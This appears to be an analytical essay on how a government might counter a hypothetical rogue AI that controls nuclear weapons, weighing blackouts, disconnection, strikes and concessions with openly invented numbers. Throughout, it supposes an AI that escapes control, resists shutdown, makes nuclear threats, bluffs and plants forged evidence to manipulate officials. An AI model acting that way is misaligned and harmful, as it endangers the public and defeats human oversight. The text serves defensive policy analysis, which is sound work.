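Suppose that a long blackout reduces the AI's capability by 60 percent for 10 days, until it finds power elsewhere. This is equivalent to losing all of its capability for 6 days. The blackout also reduces the capability of the human response by 40 percent for 60 days, because repairing equipment, replacing missing staff and restoring supply chains takes time. This is equivalent to a total loss for 24 days, four times as long as the AI's. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either side's capability in this way.

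The blackout hurts the AI more than it hurts people only at first. During the first 10 days, the AI loses 6 capability-days and people lose 4. Over the next 50 days, the AI is back at full strength and people lose another 20. If the government were confident of recovering the weapons or removing the last copies of the AI within 10 days, the blackout might be a good idea despite the totals. However, the government would have to do that work during the blackout, with 60 percent of its usual capability.

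Other measures would leave the public's services alone. Suppose the owners of 30 sites disconnect the AI's machines, which also reduces its capability by 60 percent for 10 days. If a few of the owners' other customers lose service, the human response might lose 2 percent of its capability for the same period. The AI still loses 6 capability-days, but people lose only 0.2.

The test is better at ruling options out than at justifying them. It leaves out any further nuclear attack, and any deaths that don't weaken the response. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of capability. An AI that had lost 60 percent of its computing power could still send an order to fire, so even an option that clearly passed the test might leave the nuclear danger unchanged.

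### Backup power, offline controls and practice

Preparation could reverse the result of the blackout example. Backup power at hospitals, waterworks, phone masts and command centers would reduce the initial loss. Offline controls, which work without a network, would shorten the recovery because crews could operate pumps and switches without waiting for missing or corrupted software to be restored. Staff who had practiced working by hand could keep more services running in the meantime.

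In the table, the AI loses 6 capability-days in every row. The effects of preparation are invented too.

| Preparation | Human loss | Duration | Capability-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60 days | 24 |
| Backup power | 25% | 60 days | 15 |
| Backup power and offline controls | 25% | 20 days | 5 |
| Both, plus practiced manual operation | 10% | 20 days | 2 |

With backup power alone, people would still lose more than twice as much from the blackout as the AI would. The blackout passes the test only if offline controls also shorten the recovery.

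After Spain's experience, Castro-Delgado and colleagues recommend several measures of this kind, including satellite phones, analog radios, paper procedures and lists of patients who use medical equipment at home. They also want emergency services to rehearse blackouts together. The unused radios in Spain are a good reason to do so, since buying the equipment was clearly not enough.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends giving critical data centers priority for electricity and stronger backup systems. That makes sense against a foreign attack or a storm, but it would also protect a rogue AI running inside them. If better backup power reduced the AI's loss from 60 to 20 percent, the AI would lose only 2 capability-days, and even the best-prepared country in the table would no longer come out ahead. For this threat, it would be more useful to prepare hospitals and waterworks to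 run without the cloud than to give data centers more backup power.

### Starting with what can be undone

The government would have poor information about where the AI was and how well it was prepared. Suppose the government cut the power and learned two days later that the AI had moved to another country. If it could restore most services within three more days, people would lose 40 percent of their capability for five days, or 2 capability-days instead of 24. If it had destroyed the transformers, finding out early would help much less. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that delivery times for transformers have grown from under a year to more than four years.

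A government should normally disconnect a machine before cutting off a building, and cut off a building before blacking out a region. It should leave destroying equipment until last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives related advice about competition between states over advanced AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The paper is not about a rogue AI, but keeping options open is at least as valuable when nobody knows what the adversary wants.

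Reversible measures can be fast. Thirty owners could disconnect their machines in the same minute, which would do far less damage than 30 bombs and probably carry less risk of war. The main objection, that gradual escalation gives the AI time to adapt, is stronger if some owners refuse or the AI controls their switches, because the government might then have only one chance to surprise it.

Even a reversible shutdown can take hours to undo and can kill people. AWS needed almost 12 hours to recover after its engineers had corrected the original fault. Spain needed most of a day to restore its grid, even with every engineer trying to help, and people died in the blackout.

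### When the alternative is extinction

Someone might object that if the AI would otherwise kill everyone or rule over people permanently, a government should accept almost any damage to stop it, including a blackout that killed millions.

The arithmetic behind this argument is simple. Let L be the number of people who would die if the AI won, and D the number the government's measure would kill. Let p be the chance that the AI wins without the measure, and q the chance that it wins with it. On a count of lives alone, the measure is worth taking if

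(p − q) × L > D

With L at 8 billion and D at 100 million, the measure is worth taking if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations, or thought permanent subjection as bad as death, would accept more damage for a smaller benefit.

This is a serious argument, and the scale of the damage alone does not refute it. But it depends on q being lower than p. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning if the government holds back, and a 12 percent chance after a blackout that weakens people more than it weakens the AI. The blackout then adds 160 million expected deaths from extinction to the 100 million it causes directly. A larger L makes the blackout look worse in this case, because L is multiplied by p − q, which is negative.

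The argument holds only if the government knows that the AI can destroy or permanently dominate humanity and is likely to try. The government would also need good reason to think that the measure would reach enough copies of the AI and that people could still deal with the rest. It would also have to know that no less damaging measure would work nearly as well, and that other nuclear states would not respond with a war that itself threatened civilization.

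In the six-weapon case, the government would know very little about whether the AI threatened humanity as a whole. Five more nuclear detonations could kill millions of people, but not everyone. Evidence of a threat to humanity would have to come from something else, such as signs that the AI was taking over a large nuclear arsenal or developing a biological weapon.

A drastic measure might not work even if the danger were real. Vermeer has doubts about both a nuclear pulse and a worldwide internet shutdown, and complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios.

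An AI could also exploit the argument by faking evidence that humanity was about to die, so that a frightened government would black out its own country. It might do this if it could withstand a long blackout better than people could.

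## Whether to strike while the AI holds weapons in reserve

A government might decide against a strike because the strike would harm its own people, or because the AI could respond with its five reserve weapons. Officials in a crisis would probably fear both, but only the second fear would disappear if the AI lost its weapons, accepted a deal or turned out to be bluffing.

### Self-deterrence

Self-deterrence means holding back from a strike because of consequences that the adversary has not threatened. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces the term to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it mostly meant American or NATO reluctance to use nuclear weapons, for instance on West German soil. He notes that some people misused it for the fear of Soviet retaliation, which is ordinary deterrence. By his definition, fear of the AI's five weapons would also be ordinary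 deterrence, while a government would be deterring itself if it held back because a blackout could kill people or because bombing a data center could anger the host country.

Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) gives two main reasons why nuclear states have not used their weapons since 1945 against countries that could not reply in kind, even in wars they went on to lose. The effects would be horrendous, as the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s made especially clear, and the user's reputation would suffer badly. Each decision to hold back made the next one easier, until non-use became a tradition. Paul considers this weaker than a taboo, since nuclear states openly plan to use their weapons in some circumstances.

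Paul's reasons apply much more to the government than to the AI. A government that fired a nuclear weapon at a warehouse in another country would still have to answer to allies and voters, even if it argued that the AI had broken the tradition first. The AI has no allies or trade to lose. It would need a reputation for restraint only if it wanted to bargain, because nobody makes concessions to an attacker they expect to fire anyway.

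Some self-deterrence rests on mistakes. Michaels cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how British leaders in the 1930s became more cautious because they greatly overestimated the damage German bombers could do. In October 1962, President Kennedy worried that an attack on Cuba would lead the Soviet Union to seize West Berlin. He was thinking partly of the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956, a comparison Michaels considers questionable.

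An adversary can encourage fears like these without threatening anything. Lawrence Freedman, whom Michaels also discusses, thought a hint in the right place might be enough. A rogue AI could forge a message suggesting that a nuclear-armed host country would retaliate for a strike on its soil, and let the government considering the strike find it. Officials would therefore need to know where each of their fears came from.

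### Why the AI would hold weapons back

Schelling argued that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because people give in to avoid the violence still to come. He also recognized that an attacker often has to use some violence to make the threat believable. In 1847, American troops shelled the Mexican port of Veracruz until it surrendered. They captured Mexico City later that year, and Schelling thought the Mexican government did not need to be told what the troops could do to it.

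The AI's first detonation serves the same purpose as the shelling of Veracruz, and its five remaining weapons are most of its bargaining power. Using one to destroy a city would leave it with four and make the government much angrier, and firing all five would leave it with none to bargain with. The AI therefore has a reason not to fire as long as it expects to gain something by bargaining.

A strike could remove the AI's reason for holding weapons in reserve. If the AI expects to lose a weapon in the next ten minutes, it gains nothing by saving it. It might also fire if it believed the government was about to destroy the last copy of the AI, though it would have less reason to fire over the loss of one data center among 50.

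Schelling thought nuclear weapons changed war mainly through their speed. Past victors had time to reconsider before they inflicted the worst harm they could on a defeated country, whereas a nuclear war could be over within the time a person can stay awake. The pause after the AI's first detonation is therefore valuable to the government, and a strike would probably end it.

### The record of nuclear blackmail

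Holding weapons in reserve has not worked especially well for states. Sechser and Fuhrmann (*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, 2013) studied more than 200 demands that states backed with threats of force between 1918 and 2001, and found that demands from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, gives success rates of 20 percent for nuclear states and 32 percent for the rest. Nuclear states succeeded only 16 percent of the time against opponents without nuclear weapons.

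The nuclear states succeeded ten times, which implies about 50 attempts. With so few cases, the gap between 20 and 32 percent could be chance, but these figures are no evidence that nuclear weapons helped.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools of conquest, and that using them to punish an opponent would also badly damage the user's own interests. In *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, the conclusion of their 2017 book, they say nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes the threat. A state that carried it out could face military retaliation, sanctions and a lasting loss of standing. According to a summary of the book on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear policy, the state making the demand also usually has less at stake than the state resisting it.

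Sechser and Fuhrmann's point about conquest applies to an AI. A nuclear explosion cannot make engineers repair the AI's chips or keep a power station running, so the AI would need people to comply. Their other reasons for doubting nuclear threats mostly do not apply. Sanctions and lost standing would hardly matter to the AI, it may be fighting for its existence, and it has already detonated one weapon. They also accept that a nuclear threat can be believable from a state that has no conventional forces, faces extreme provocation or is desperate. A hunted AI with no army might fit all three descriptions.

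The research suggests that some of the AI's threats would be more believable than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann find nuclear weapons more useful for defense than for making demands. Schelling similarly thought that people readily believe a country will defend its homeland, but that other threats take work to make convincing. A threat to fire if the government tries to destroy the AI resembles defending a homeland, while a threat to fire unless people hand over a thousand data centers is blackmail. If the pattern holds for an AI, refusing its demand may be safer than it seems, and attacking it may be more dangerous.

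Other scholars dispute the findings about states. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* object that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort comparisons with states without them. One reviewer, Beardsley, questions whether some results depend on arbitrary choices about which side counts as the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis. In a rival study discussed in CNAS (2014), Matthew Kroenig argues that the side with more nuclear weapons has an advantage in a crisis. That advantage would mean little against an AI, because it would have no cities to threaten.

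Downes and Glaser (2026) raise an objection that matters more here in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. States can often see a crisis coming and stay out of it, so those that end up in one tend to be well matched. The target of a surprise threat has no chance to back out beforehand. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they argue that a large advantage in the ability to do nuclear damage should help the side making the demand in such cases. They still find that only about 30 percent of nuclear demands succeed. The six-weapon case is much closer to a surprise than to a crisis that both sides chose, so the record of nuclear states may make the AI's position look weaker than it is.

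These threats also tended to be vague. *Standoffs*, another chapter by Sechser and Fuhrmann, quotes the political scientist Robert Art, who found that states making nuclear threats usually left themselves room to back down. An AI that detonated a weapon and then issued a demand would leave itself much less room.

### American bombs in August 1945

Only the United States has used a nuclear weapon, threatened to use more and waited for a response. After the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, President Truman warned Japan to expect "a rain of ruin from the air". Schelling wrote that the political target of the bomb was the survivors in Tokyo, who had to decide whether to risk another bombing.

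Japan's leaders did not know how many more bombs the Americans had. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, chief of the naval general staff, doubted that the United States had enough radioactive material for many more. On August 9, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, War Minister Korechika Anami told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred bombs and that Tokyo might be next. The figure came from a captured American fighter pilot, Marcus McDilda, who knew nothing about the atomic bomb and had made up an answer under brutal interrogation.

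After Nagasaki, the United States had no other bomb ready to drop. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb program, expected one more to be ready after August 17 or 18, then three in September and three in October. On August 10, Truman barred further atomic bombings without his express approval. Toyoda was close to the truth about the immediate danger, but Anami's figure was about 14 times the number of bombs Groves expected to have by the end of October.

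Anami still opposed surrender on the Allied terms after reporting the estimate of a hundred bombs. Japan surrendered within a week, but the Soviet Union had also entered the war against it, and historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet entry mattered more. The case is therefore weak evidence that an unknown reserve forces a government to give in, and better evidence that a government facing one may know very little about it.

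An AI could claim any number of weapons, and a government could easily end up relying on a source as poor as McDilda. The AI would be worse off than Truman in one respect, because it probably could not make more weapons. A second detonation would prove that the first weapon was not its only one, but would also leave the AI with one fewer.

### When a strike has the lower expected loss

The government can treat its choice as a calculation. Let p be the chance that a strike destroys any given one of the five weapons. Let u1 be the chance that the AI then fires any given surviving weapon, and u0 the chance that it fires any given weapon if the government holds back. Let K be the harm from the strike itself, including self-inflicted harm and any war with the host country. The unit is the harm from one of the AI's weapons, so K = 1 means the strike does as much harm as one more detonation.

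If the government strikes, an average of 5(1 − p) weapons survive, so the expected loss is 5(1 − p)u1 + K. If it holds back, the expected loss is 5u0. Striking is better when

5(1 − p)u1 + K < 5u0

Dividing by five shows that u0 must exceed (1 − p)u1 + K/5. The table gives this threshold for several kinds of strike, again with invented numbers.

| Type of strike | p | u1 | K | Strike if u0 is above |
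|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in well-known locations | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Weapons in poorly known locations | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Well-known locations, more harm from the strike | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.70 |
| A raid that recovers the weapons | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Data centers only, and the AI fires everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Never |
| Data centers only, and the AI mostly cannot fire | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

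In the first row, the strike destroys 90 percent of the weapons on average, and the AI fires any that survive. The expected loss is 0.5 from surviving weapons plus 1 from the strike itself (K), for a total of 1.5. The government should strike only if it thinks the AI would otherwise fire each weapon with a probability above 0.3. Two-thirds of that threshold comes from K, so making the strike less harmful would help more than making it more accurate.

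A strike on data centers destroys no weapons, so it helps only if it makes the AI less likely to fire. With K at 0.5, the strike has to lower the chance that the AI fires each weapon by more than 10 percentage points. Bombing the copy of the AI that controls the weapons might do that, but bombing any other copy would only give the AI a new reason to fire.

The calculation treats five detonations as exactly five times as bad as one, and a detonation in a desert as just as bad as one in a city. A government that especially fears losing five cities at once would also consider the chance that the strike fails completely. That chance can be much higher if all the weapons' locations come from one source.

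The government would know least about u0, the chance that the AI fires if left alone. Perkovich (2026) warns in *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* that loose talk about nuclear threats helps people who want to exploit fear of nuclear weapons without seriously intending to use them. The AI's first detonation, at a remote site, is little evidence of whether it would destroy a city.

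### If there are more or fewer than five

The government could undercount the AI's weapons. Suppose the AI has ten and the government strikes the five it knows about. With the numbers in the first row, the strike leaves an average of 5.5 weapons, and the AI fires all of them. The expected loss is 6.5, compared with 10u0 for holding back, so striking is better only if u0 exceeds 0.65, rather than 0.3.

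Suppose instead that the AI has only two weapons and the other three locations are decoys. The strike still does as much harm as before but can prevent less. Its expected loss is 1.2, compared with 2u0 for holding back, so the threshold rises to 0.6. If the AI has only one weapon, the expected loss from the strike is 1.1, which is more than the loss from letting the AI fire it.

With these numbers, a mistake in either direction makes striking less attractive. The AI could exploit this by claiming to have ten weapons when it had five. If the government believed the claim, it would be much less willing to strike, and the AI would have used up nothing.

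### The price of giving in

Holding back might also mean giving the AI what it wants. Let C be the cost of that concession, in the same unit as before, and let u0 be the chance that the AI fires each weapon even after getting its way. Striking is then better when

5(1 − p)u1 + K < 5u0 + C

In the first row of the table, conceding something worth 0.5 lowers the threshold for u0 from 0.3 to 0.2. When C is above 1.5, striking is better even if the AI is certain to keep its word.

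The government could also refuse the AI's demands without striking. Suppose the AI would fire each weapon with probability 0.4 after a refusal and 0.1 after a concession, and the concession itself counts as a loss of 0.8. Refusing has an expected loss of 2, and conceding has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Conceding is then better than refusing, and slightly better than the strike in the first row, which has an expected loss of 1.5.

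But the AI would still have five weapons and could make another demand. If there is a 50 percent chance of an equally harmful demand after each concession, and the government always gives in, the expected loss from concessions doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. That brings the total expected loss to 2.1, which is worse than refusing. This total is somewhat optimistic, because it keeps the chance of firing at 0.1 however long the demands continue.

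The AI's demands also matter. Leaving ten sites running for a week would do little harm, and the government could reverse the decision. Giving the AI new data centers would make it more capable and its next demand harder to refuse.

### Orders to fire if the AI is cut off

Standing orders to fire if contact is lost could deter the government from disconnecting the AI. The Soviet Perimeter system worked on a similar principle. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

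Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automatic launch can make a threat more believable, since a computer would carry it out however terrible the consequences. They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the public, using a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable and more effective than vague ones. Automating the launch sometimes strengthened this effect, but the results were inconsistent. People answering a survey about Estonia also face far less pressure than a government does after a real detonation.

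A standing order deters the government from disconnecting the AI only if the government knows about the order, so the AI would have to announce it. The AI could just as easily announce an order that did not exist.

Suppose the owners of the data centers disconnect the AI quietly, with K at only 0.1. Let s be the chance that a standing order exists and would work. If there is no working order, suppose the AI still has a 20 percent chance of firing each weapon, mainly because the owners might miss the copy in control. Then u1 is s + 0.2(1 − s). If s is 0.1, the expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the 2 from refusing the demand and waiting. If s is 0.5, the expected loss is 3.1. Disconnecting the AI is better than waiting only if s is below about 0.22.

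Standing orders matter much less for a strike on the weapons. In the first row of the table, the AI already fires every surviving weapon, so an order to do so would not make the result worse. But such an order would make waiting more dangerous, because an ordinary network failure could trigger it.

### What the AI needs from people

The AI might hold back out of self-interest, since it would run on electricity that people generate and on chips that only people can currently make in quantity. Generous and colleagues warn that force may fail against an AI with its own compute or energy, which suggests that the AI has more to lose before it acquires either.

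Electricity is probably the weaker constraint, since the AI needs little of it. Chips are harder to replace, because making them requires specialized factories, a long chain of suppliers and thousands of trained workers. An AI that planned to operate for decades would have good reason to keep that industry working.

Five nuclear explosions would leave most of the world's industry standing, so the AI's dependence on people is a stronger reason to avoid starting a war between nuclear states than to avoid using its five weapons. It could also choose targets that it did not need. The most immediate danger to the AI might be the human reaction, since governments that had refused to black out whole regions might agree to it after losing a city. If the AI held back for fear of a blackout that nobody had threatened, that would be self-deterrence.

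This kind of restraint would work only while the AI expected to survive. If a strike was about to destroy its last copy, the AI would no longer need chip factories. Dependence on people should therefore lower u0 much more than u1. If it lowered u0 from 0.4 to 0.2 and left u1 at 1, holding back would have an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.5 for the strike in the first row.

The restraint could weaken if the AI acquired its own power plants, factories and robots. An AI that wanted only to finish a short task might have no such restraint. The government could try to preserve the restraint by refusing any concession that gave the AI control of power supplies or chip production. Money or temporary use of a data center would be safer concessions.

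### Striking, delaying, bargaining and disconnecting

Delay could make a later strike more effective. Suppose p is only 0.65 today because the government has a poor idea of where the weapons are, but another week of searching could raise it to 0.9. Striking today has an expected loss of 2.75. If there is a 10 percent chance that the AI fires each weapon during that week, waiting and then striking has an expected loss of 1.95. Waiting is better if that chance is below about 28 percent.

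Delay could also show whether the AI was bluffing, but waiting is dangerous. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is serious, and that a serious AI would fire at its deadline 80 percent of the time. If the deadline passes without an attack, the chance that the AI is serious falls to about 17 percent. But by waiting, the government accepts a 40 percent chance of another detonation.

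The next table compares the options using the numbers above. In every row, the AI would fire each weapon with probability 0.4 if the government simply refused its demand.

| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Give in, with no further demands | 1.3 |
| Strike weapons in well-known locations | 1.5 |
| Disconnect quietly, 10% chance of a working standing order | 1.5 |
| Search for a week, then strike | 1.95 |
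| Refuse and hold back | 2.0 |
| Give in, with a 50% chance of another demand each time | 2.1 |
| Strike weapons in poorly known locations | 2.75 |
| Disconnect quietly, 50% chance of a working standing order | 3.1 |

Giving in, striking and disconnecting can each turn out better or worse than refusing. The best choice depends on whether the AI will make more demands, where its weapons are and whether it has left standing orders. The government would know little about any of these at first, so it would have a strong reason to find out more before doing anything irreversible.

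Bargaining could provide the time, because the AI has more to gain from keeping its weapons than from firing them while it expects to benefit from talks. The government could offer small, reversible concessions and use the talks to learn what the AI wants and how it communicates. The government would have to be careful about lying, because the AI could stop believing its assurances after one broken promise.

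Quiet disconnection would work best if the break looked like an ordinary fault. But a standing order would take effect whatever caused the break, so the government should first try to find out who holds the weapons and what their instructions are. The same information could make a raid possible. According to the first table, the risk that the weapons will be fired can be much lower for a raid to be worth attempting than for any bombing.

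The case for striking immediately is strongest if the AI is about to fire. If u0 is 0.9, holding back has an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 2.75 for even the strike against poorly known locations. But frightened officials might raise their estimate of u0 without new evidence. To justify a higher estimate, they would need specific evidence, such as an intercepted order to fire or signs that the AI's helpers were preparing a weapon. They would also have to consider whether the AI had planted that evidence to make them attack the wrong place.
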